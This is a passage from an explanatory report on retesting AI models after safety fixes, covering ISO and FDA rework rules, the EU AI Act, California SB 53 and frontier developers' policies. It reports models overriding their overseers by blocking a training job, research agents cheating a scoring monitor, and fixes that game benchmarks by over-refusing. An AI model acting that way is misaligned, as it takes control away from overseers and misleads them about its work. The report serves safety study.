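The evidence comes mostly from one company's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Newer models still misbehave in other scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run a training job the model had objected to. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the job without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The models always told the team, which is far better than blackmail, but they still overrode the people in charge. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would provoke failures, partly by trying them on Opus 4.5, so these figures don't indicate how often models would do this in real use.

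### Automating the repair

Finding a correction that generalises takes many attempts. In August 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reported giving this work to Claude (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts and weakness to jailbreaks, in small open models with two to seven billion weights. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote down a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and submitted it for scoring. The agents could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

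Each fault had three to five benchmarks that the agents knew by name. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that leaves any one benchmark unimproved gets a total of zero.

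In one test, a team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. The ordinary average of the three results is about 20%, which looks like modest progress, but the geometric mean is zero. In a larger trial with jailbreaks, three teams each improved results on the benchmark they were working on, but their winning methods had almost no average effect on the others. Some methods scored well simply by refusing more requests, and the worst of them answered only 6% of harmless ones.

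With several benchmarks, the repairs generalised much better. Anthropic reports that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For each fault, Chen and colleagues also withheld a benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then used Petri, a tool in which one model invents multi-turn scenarios to provoke misconduct in another, and the repaired models did better on almost every fault. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. A check on general ability rejected methods that seriously damaged it, but the check could miss a drop of about ten points.

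Higher benchmark scores did not always mean better behaviour. For deception, Petri's score (lower is safer) was 7.5 for the untrained model, 5.4 for a mid-ranked method and 5.7 for the top-ranked one. Moving from the mid-ranked method to the top-ranked one apparently improved only the benchmark results. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they examined only four methods for each of two faults, but the pattern would be expected if the later methods were increasingly fitted to the benchmarks.

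The agents also did better than 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours per proposal. The comparison is uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early checkpoint of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint scored 65% for alignment, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. The repair aimed to improve results on Petri, which was also used to measure alignment, so the 65% is weaker evidence of generalisation than the results on the small models.

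A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. The most common kind, with 26 cases, was rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, which drug inspectors call testing into compliance. In ten cases an agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. No confirmed cheat became the reported method for any fault, and only one, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three in its rankings. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

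## What standards, laws and company policies require after a modification

No law in Europe or the United States explicitly requires developers of general-purpose AI models to retest a corrected model before release, as manufacturers must do with a corrected medical device. European rules come closest, because they make release conditional on a finding that the model's risks are acceptable. California requires developers to publish what they assessed. The leading companies' policies call for a new evaluation mainly when a model has become more capable, so a modification meant to make a model safer may not trigger one.

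### Product quality rules

Clause 8.7 of ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard, requires an organisation that corrects a failed product to verify that the product now meets requirements. The organisation must also record the fault, the action it took, any concession, and who made the decision. The standard is voluntary, but customers often require certification.

Aerospace manufacturers follow AS9100, a stricter version of ISO 9001. Its clause on failed products, *Control of Nonconforming Outputs*, restricts accepting a product "as is" or repairing it, because either way the product still doesn't meet its requirements. Both options need approval from the organisation responsible for the design or from someone to whom it has delegated authority. If the product also departs from the contract, the customer has to agree. If an AI developer followed this rule and put a filter around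 a model whose weights still failed the criterion set for them, the people who set that criterion would have to approve the release, not just the team responsible for the launch.

Clause 8.3.4 of ISO 13485, the relevant standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to rework products using a documented procedure that accounts for the damage rework might do. After the rework, the manufacturer must verify that the product meets "applicable acceptance criteria and regulatory requirements".

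The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonconforming Product* (1999), section 820.90 of the medical device rules, required "retesting and reevaluation" after rework to ensure that the product met its "current approved specifications". The manufacturer also had to document any adverse effect of the rework. On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced these rules with its Quality Management System Regulation, which incorporates ISO 13485 by reference. Companies that sell devices in America must therefore still retest after rework, now under an ISO clause that is voluntary elsewhere.

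The words "current" and "applicable" allow a reworked product to be tested against a different limit from the original one. Suppose a factory builds an infusion pump in January to deliver a drug within 5% of the set rate. The pump fails, and by the time the factory reworks it in June, engineers have tightened the limit to 3% for all pumps. Testing against the January limit would put an obsolete pump on the market. But the same wording also allows a looser limit. If the pump was off by 6% and the engineers have since approved a limit of 7%, it passes without any rework. To prevent abuse, another part of the quality system requires the manufacturer to review and approve a design change before putting it into effect.

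A model developer can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the retest results against both the original and the current criteria. Results against the original criteria show whether the modification worked, while the current criteria determine whether the model may be released. If the current criteria are looser, the developer should explain why, with reasons that don't depend on this model having failed.

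AI developers have their own voluntary management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists among its influences. It calls for a new risk assessment when significant changes occur and for corrective action after a failure, but has no separate clause on verifying a corrected product.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Medical device rules assume that a product stays the same once it is approved, so they don't work well for software that its maker retrains every few months. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one.

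The FDA's guidance on plans for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

1. a description of the planned modifications;
2. a protocol for making and testing them, with acceptance criteria for each;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how they may affect one another.

For example, the manufacturer of a program that looks for melanoma in photographs might plan to retrain it on pictures from a new camera. The manufacturer commits in advance that the retrained version will find at least 92% of melanomas and correctly clear at least 80% of harmless moles. If it finds only 90% of melanomas, the guidance advises the manufacturer to record the failure and not implement the modification, so patients keep the approved version. The guidance is not binding, but the authorised plan has legal force, because a manufacturer that departs from it may need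 a new authorisation.

This arrangement settles, before anyone has a result to defend, whether the current or the original criteria apply. The plan also requires each new version to pass. Approving the training recipe would not be enough, because a recipe that usually works can still produce a bad model by chance, as Choi and colleagues found. They propose going further with "recipe cards", which would state how often runs of a recipe miss the required level and who accepted that rate. In their survey of 300 fine-tuned language models, no published model card gave that rate.

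The plans work less well for repairs, because a manufacturer can foresee a new camera but can't easily describe in advance a fault that nobody knows about. A frontier developer could still adopt the most important part of the plans by setting the pass mark for any repaired version before the first evaluation.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act has an explicit rule on modified systems, but it applies only to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after any "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to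 learn in use, changes that the provider set out at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, which is similar to how the FDA's plans work.

By definition, a substantial modification happens after a system has reached the market or entered service. If a system fails its tests before then and the provider changes it, the rule doesn't apply, and the changed system goes through its first assessment. These duties don't yet apply to most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys.

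General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act, which is already in force. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice. Developers don't have to sign it, but signing is the simplest way to show that they comply.

The Code comes close to requiring re-verification. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, it has to reduce them and repeat the assessment. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the same sequence: if a risk is unacceptable, "we implement appropriate mitigations and then reassess the risk." But the signatory chooses the tests, so the Code doesn't guarantee that the repeat assessment will include the one the model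 failed.

Once a model is on the market, the signatory must update its report to the EU's AI Office if something materially undermines its reasons for calling the risks acceptable, such as further post-training that materially changes what the model can do. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model.

OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high "unless additional mitigation measures are implemented that sufficiently minimize risk". It will update its report after a material change, and every six months it will decide whether the report needs an update for its most capable models. It may skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.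 For smaller changes it has "lighter-touch" evaluations, which it "may" run "from time to time", for instance when it releases an updated model. A developer that has just repaired a fault could reasonably argue that capabilities haven't changed and that the model is safer than before, and it may well be right, but it would need to retest the model to know.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Almost any fine-tuning uses far less, but the fine-tuning experiments in earlier sections show that a modification using little computing power can weaken a model's refusals.

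### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to need a new report.

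OpenAI uses its governance framework to comply with both SB 53 and the European Code. The framework sets out when OpenAI will update its European reports, but has no separate test for a substantial modification under California law.

SB 53 sets no passing score for evaluations and does not forbid the release of a model that failed one, but it can make a developer's voluntary commitments enforceable. A developer whose framework commits it to retest every modified model breaks the law if it doesn't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that fines can reach $1 million per violation, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework. Vague wording makes a violation harder to prove, which gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will" in their frameworks.

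New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely follows the Californian law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so failing some evaluations would have legally barred release. Amendments agreed with the governor removed this prohibition.

### What triggers a new evaluation under company policies

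The developer's own policy therefore determines most of what happens to a modified frontier model. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Trigger for a new evaluation or analysis | What blocks release | Who decides | How criteria change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
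| Anthropic | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model, plus a general report every three to six months | A judgement by the company's leaders that the risk is not justified | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | These two propose and the board approves, with a public log |
| OpenAI | A "new or updated deployment" that might cross a capability threshold not yet covered by safeguards | Crossing a threshold without sufficient safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board may reverse | By the same process as a release decision |
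| Google DeepMind | New capabilities that could undermine the case for calling the risk acceptable | Reaching a critical capability level while the remaining risk is unacceptable | Google's internal governance bodies | Google may raise or lower its alert thresholds as it learns more |

All three triggers depend on capability, which suits the policies' main concern, a model that can help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. They are less suited to a model that failed because it lied about its work. If a developer fine-tunes such a model to be more honest and the fine-tuning also makes it easier to jailbreak, the model has gained no new skill, so none of the triggers clearly applies.

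Google DeepMind has the most explicit procedure for later versions. Its staff check checkpoints for a material change in capability after a post-training run, using evidence such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the tests for dangerous abilities. They do a full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The first check takes so little work that staff can repeat it often, but a model with weaker refusals and the same benchmark scores would pass it.

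OpenAI's policy covers updated models in principle, but a footnote exempts some of them. If a model did not cross the "High" threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes from it "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The same applies to distilled versions, which are smaller models trained to imitate the original, and to quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. GPT-6 Astra crossed the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so the exemption doesn't apply to its successors in that field.

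OpenAI's framework also changed how the company tests a modified safeguard. The company used to rerun its capability tests on the model with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls "flawed". Under the new approach, it sets a metric and a passing threshold for each safeguard. A filter can then fail even when the overall score is acceptable, for instance because the model refused the questions the filter missed.

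Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a schedule rather than with each model. Its policy would not require a separate risk analysis for a repaired Claude model that was no more capable than the last, and the next general report might be up to six months away. Anthropic also publishes a system card with test results for a new model, but as a separate practice. The policy does require something like re-verification in one area, protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep these "equally or more robust" over time, including classifiers at least as strong as its first ones, and it can keep that promise only by comparing each new classifier with the old one.

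### Whether a failed test blocks release, and who can override it

A bad score does not automatically stop a release under any of the three policies. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but a score above one leads to a judgement based on all the evidence and sometimes to a deeper study. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance. It explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

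A reasonable argument against a fixed rule is that tests break, as earlier sections described, and a rule that a broken test could trigger would soon lose support inside the company. But without a fixed rule, people who want to release a model can dispute what each failure means, case by case.

xAI, the developer of Grok, went the other way in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It set numerical conditions for deployment, among them that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Anyone with the same test can tell whether a modified model meets such a condition. The honesty figure also shows that a precise criterion can be a very lenient one.

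It is easier to establish who has the power to override. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has no veto. Company leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects most of the board. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve it first. Google DeepMind's arrangements are less clear. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the policy's new governance section as thin and the framework as a whole as still reliant on internal judgement.

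Stelling and colleagues found the same pattern more widely when they scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and the frameworks often left unclear who had the final say or a veto. The scores date from December 2025, before Anthropic and Google DeepMind issued the versions compared here, and they don't measure whether companies did what they had written.

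OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over dishonesty and overreach, although its capability thresholds did not require it to. Its framework treats such behaviour chiefly as evidence about whether a very capable model is safe to deploy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after it released the model's successor, describes a tighter process, in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in these decisions. This is an improvement on a policy that looks only at capability, but the post doesn't state what result a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed to pass.

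### Changing the criteria after a failure

All three companies can change their criteria, and each has a defensible reason to want that freedom, since some of the early thresholds were guesses. But it is difficult to tell whether a new criterion is better or just more convenient for the company.

Google DeepMind's policy allows staff to change an alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff investigate. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the response "may include updating the alert threshold". A threshold that triggers too early should be adjusted, but the same staff would be changing it in response to the result that triggered the investigation, with a model waiting for release. The policy does not require them to confirm the new threshold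 on a different model.

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are fairly strict, though OpenAI itself judges whether the change meaningfully increases the risk.

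OpenAI has been slower to add criteria than it expected. Its 2025 framework had no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. The framework required a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified one, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached it. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision of the framework as future work. By then, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and allowed Astra workloads to resume only under stricter isolation. These were serious measures, but OpenAI was designing them after the model they applied to had been built.

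Anthropic's policy changes are the best documented because the company logs each one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. The company released four more versions by July. Two revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research, and another revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The July revision clarified that AI does not cross the research threshold if progress merely stays constant, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help.

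The log contains no evidence that Anthropic made these changes to get a particular model through, but an earlier change did follow a missed deadline. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the company finished a round of evaluations in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and argued that the shorter interval had forced its teams to rush, which is plausible. A drug inspector would still want to see such a change justified on grounds other than the missed deadline.

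Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal in its safety roadmap less ambitious simply because it failed to reach it. This rule applies only to the roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments, and not to its capability thresholds.

Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This addresses one complaint by Stelling and colleagues, who found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders could not tell this from legitimate adaptation when a company kept no log of changes. But SB 53 still allows a developer to loosen a criterion, explain why, and release the model that failed the old one. A developer could rule this out in its own policy by applying a looser criterion only to models whose evaluation has not begun, but neither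 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's policy contains such a rule.

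## Deciding which tests to repeat

Laws and company policies mostly let the developer choose which tests a modified model has to pass. The developer can repeat only the failed test, repeat the whole original set, or repeat that set and add new tests aimed at the change. A wider retest takes longer, but a narrow one will miss any problems the fix has caused in other behaviour.

### Three scopes

Repeating only the failed test is quick and inexpensive. Engineers comparing 20 possible fixes can't run every test on each one, and a fix that leaves the fault in place isn't worth testing further. But passing that one test is a poor basis for a release. Suppose the model passed the other 39 tests in a set of 40, and a fix has a 1% chance of turning each of those passes into a failure. If these risks are independent, about one fix in three will cause at least one new failure, which the developer won't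 detect by repeating only the test the model originally failed.

Repeating the whole set of tests finds such damage. In *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues (2025) advise small companies that build medical AI to re-evaluate all their earlier metrics after any modification, however simple it looks. They had not yet piloted the framework when they published it, but the advice is practical for a company with a handful of automated metrics. A frontier developer's set also includes work by outside specialists and long attacks by human testers, so a full repeat may delay a release by weeks. Full repeats also produce more false alarms. If a sound model has a 2% chance of failing each test through bad luck, it has a 55% chance of failing at least one of 40 tests, and someone has to investigate each failure.

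Even the whole original set of tests has gaps, because the developer chose it before anyone knew what the fix would be. Fraser and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on any safety benchmark. If the original set contains only harmful requests, a fix that makes the model refuse far too much will look like a complete success. New tests aimed at the change can catch this, but they take the most work per test, because someone has to write the items and check the grader. The developer should also run the new tests on the version that failed, to find out whether the fix caused a bad result or the problem was already there.

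The developer can save time without dropping any tests by running the failed test first, then the automated ones, and keeping the slow human testing for a version that has passed everything else. After any change to the weights, the safest default is to repeat every test, and anyone who wants to leave one out should have to give a reason specific to that test.

### Resubmitted batches

Manufacturers settled a similar question long ago for batches checked by acceptance sampling, in which an inspector examines a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch according to the number of defects. The international standard for this, ISO 2859-1, has a clause on batches resubmitted after rejection, called "Resubmitted lots" in the current edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Quality Magazine traces the standard back to MIL-STD-105, an American military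 standard.

Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), a supplier whose batch is rejected must first re-examine or retest every unit and remove or correct the defective ones. A "responsible authority" named in the contract or a similar document then decides whether the new inspection will cover all classes of defect or only those that caused the rejection, and whether it will be stricter than before. AI developers usually make the equivalent decisions about their own models.

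Repeating only the failed test is often reasonable for bolts. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 bolts for thickness, thread and hardness, and reject the batch because too many are thin. The supplier then measures every bolt and throws out the thin ones. Sorting doesn't change the remaining bolts' threads or hardness, so inspecting only their thickness misses little. The case for repeating only that test is weaker if the supplier plates the thin bolts instead, because plating can make high-strength steel brittle. An authority that knew this would also ask for a strength test.

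A modified model is like the plated bolts. It has a single set of weights, and fine-tuning may alter all of them, so the developer can't keep good units and discard bad ones. The developer also can't re-examine every unit, because that would mean trying every possible prompt. ISO intends its scheme for a continuing series of separate products from one producer using one process, but a model given an extra round of training comes from a different process than the version that failed.

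Two other rules in the 1963 standard would suit AI developers better. Under the first, inspectors may check every unit for critical defects, the kind likely to endanger people. A developer could similarly make it a rule never to skip tests for the most severe risks merely to save time. Under the second, resubmitted batches don't count when inspectors judge a supplier's record. If inspectors reject two out of five consecutive batches at the first attempt, they switch to stricter inspection, even if both batches pass later. A developer whose models keep failing at the first attempt could likewise run a wider set of retests.

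### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fraser and colleagues measured how much ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's refusals. They trained two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two public collections of everyday questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each collection had 14,624 pairs, with no questions about safety. They trained every combination of model and collection five times with different random seeds, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Further experiments brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They then gave the models the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a refusal test, and counted how many each model fulfilled.

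In every combination, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the originals, although nothing in the training data concerned safety. The increase also depended on the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, two versions of the Llama model that differed only in their seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests.

The team also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less harm, which suggests that most of the damage comes from new content rather than the mechanics of training. GPT-4o-mini, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, became slightly safer, probably because OpenAI adds its own protections. The open models in the study were small, and the training data taught general skills, whereas a safety fix normally includes examples of refusals. Some fixes therefore may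 not weaken refusals, but a developer can't assume that refusals will survive just because the fix was about something else.

In one commercial case, fine-tuning had side effects that raised some safety scores and lowered others. OpenAI fine-tuned two of its open gpt-oss models to label content according to a policy that the user supplies, and released the new versions in October 2025. OpenAI advises against using them as chatbots, but anyone who downloads the weights can do so. The company therefore repeated its chat safety tests and compared the new models with the originals. The table gives some of the scores from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Higher scores are better.

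| Test | Larger model, before | After | Smaller model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
| Resisting a user's attempt to hijack its instructions | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Withholding a phrase that the developer has forbidden | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Safe answers to hard prompts seeking self-harm instructions | 0.910 | 0.831 | 0.899 | 0.860 |
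| Unbiased answers to ambiguous questions | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The new models did worse than the originals on the forbidden-phrase test, even though OpenAI had used examples of conflicting instructions to train them to put the developer's instructions above the user's. OpenAI said that it would take more research to understand why. Someone who knew only what went into the training would probably have expected the score to rise, and might have skipped the test.

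### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can do more than weaken refusals. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then misbehaved in response to many queries unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from the loss of refusals, in which a model complies with harmful requests it would previously have declined. Emergent misalignment affects a much wider range of prompts, so a retest using only harmful requests may miss it.

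Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, including methods that add only a tiny adapter to the weights. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as showing the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the 2 of 12 as models in which the effect recurred across random seeds, which is a strict requirement. An effect that appears in only some training runs still matters to a developer, because the released model comes from a single run.

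The lower figure is also less reassuring for frontier developers than for people who fine-tune small models. The consistent cases were concentrated among DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights, and the effect was generally stronger in larger models (the correlation between size and severity was 0.67).

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance, because the models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. It recommends testing checkpoints during fine-tuning as well as at the end. Early stopping isn't completely reliable, however. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* mentions one model in which it removed the misalignment and another in which it only suppressed the misalignment's expression.

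Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment was broad but uneven across test questions, so a few normal answers to unrelated questions are weak evidence that a model is unaffected. They could predict how well aligned individual answers would be after the narrow fine-tuning by using the models' internal activity on the test questions, recorded beforehand. If this also works for safety fixes, a developer could use it to decide which tests to repeat first.

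These experiments show that training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects far from those examples. They don't suggest that a safety fix will turn a model malicious, because a fix normally trains the model on good examples. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Some think the training strengthens a misaligned persona the model already contained, some think the model picks up the intent behind the examples, and others think the cause lies in the training process.

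### When an old result still counts

OpenAI did not repeat every test for its content-labelling models. It had already estimated the worst-case risks of releasing the original gpt-oss models, and decided that this work "cross applies" to the new ones because it had trained them without any additional biological or cybersecurity data.

This argument is stronger than it may look, because anyone can fine-tune a published model, so a proper worst-case estimate already has to allow for people who train gpt-oss further with bad intentions. A version that OpenAI trained to label content, with no added dangerous knowledge, is unlikely to be worse than that. Some of OpenAI's other results also support the argument, although the company didn't use them for this purpose. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, at the highest reasoning setting, the larger model went from 81.3 to 80.9 and the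 smaller one from 75.7 to 76.8, so neither became much more capable. The scores rose by 4.0 and 5.2 points at the lowest setting, but the highest setting is the right one to compare because a worst-case estimate concerns what a model can do at its best.

By contrast, Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the evaluation of a published model doesn't transfer to versions other people make from it, because a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars are enough to remove its safety training. Their evidence is about refusals, and they are right about those. But removing a model's refusals doesn't add to its knowledge of virology. If the original test measured what the model could do with its refusals already disabled, the result should still hold after someone removes them. It wouldn't hold after fine-tuning on specialist data about pathogens, which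 is why OpenAI's argument depends on the absence of such data.

OpenAI reused or skipped some tests when it updated the GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna models for ChatGPT in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the update, reports that the company repeated most of its safety tests and published a new set on behaviour towards teenagers. Repeating the tests was worthwhile because it revealed a lower share of safe replies in simulated conversations about self-harm, at 90.1% for the new Sol against 96.7% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users and said it would investigate the difference. The new Sol was a different model from the one it replaced, so these figures don't measure the side effects of a small fix.

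OpenAI gave three different reasons for not running a full set on the final models:

- It skipped one of three tests for "Critical" biological ability, which concerns the design of virus shells. Sol had already scored below the warning line on the other two, and under OpenAI's majority rule the third could not change the decision.
- It skipped the tests of AI self-improvement because the new Sol was about as capable as the July version on several general tests, and OpenAI considered it below the threshold.
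- It ran the cybersecurity tests on near-final checkpoints and applied the results to the final models, because it had added no new training "designed to advance cyber capabilities" in between.

The argument about the virus-shell test is sound as far as the decision goes, but the result might still have been a useful warning. The July version had scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600, so a rise to 0.590, for example, would have been worth knowing about. The self-improvement argument relies on measurements of the new model, though not of self-improvement itself. The cybersecurity argument is the weakest of the three because it relies on the training's purpose, and training meant to improve ordinary programming could also make a model better at attacking software.

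An old result can stand in for a new test if it meets five conditions:

1. **The test hasn't changed.** OpenAI warns that scores from earlier safety documents are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.
2. **There is a specific reason why the change can't push the result past the limit.** The weights may be identical, or the old result may be a worst case that already covers the change. It isn't enough that nobody meant to affect the behaviour.
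3. **A quick measurement agrees.** The developer might compare general ability at the highest reasoning setting, or repeat a random tenth of the old test.
4. **The old result had room to spare.** If a model must score below 80% on a test of dangerous ability, a shift of three points doesn't matter at 60% but does at 78%.
5. **The developer has compared the new version with the last one it actually tested.** Otherwise small changes can add up unnoticed, as they can with repeated concessions.

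OpenAI's argument about gpt-oss meets the second condition well, and the general-knowledge scores are a reasonable check for the third. Results on refusals, honesty and obedience to instructions will rarely meet the second condition after fine-tuning.

### Minimum tests for each kind of change

The table applies these conditions to common changes. If the developer makes several changes at once, it should use the lowest row that applies. A law or a contract may require more.

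| Change | Repeat | Add | Old results that may stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier, same weights | The failed test and every test of the complete system | Harmless requests that resemble the blocked ones, and attacks designed for this classifier | All results for the model alone |
| New system prompt | The failed test and every test of behaviour that normally runs with the prompt | Attempts to override the prompt, and long conversations | Results from tests that don't use the prompt |
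| Light fine-tune | The failed test, all tests of refusals, jailbreaks, honesty and conduct with tools, and a quick check of general ability | Requests on both sides of the line that the fix tries to draw, and unrelated questions that might reveal wider misbehaviour | Worst-case results on dangerous abilities, if they meet all five conditions |
| New reinforcement learning | The whole original set, including dangerous abilities | Long tasks with tools in which the model could cheat to earn a reward | Only those that could not change the decision |
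| New base model | The whole original set, after a review of whether it is still the right set | Tests for abilities that the old model lacked | None |

After a light fine-tune, the developer also has to retest the model together with its classifiers, even if the classifiers haven't changed. A classifier that reliably caught the old model's dangerous answers may miss the same information when the new model phrases it differently.

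### A worked example

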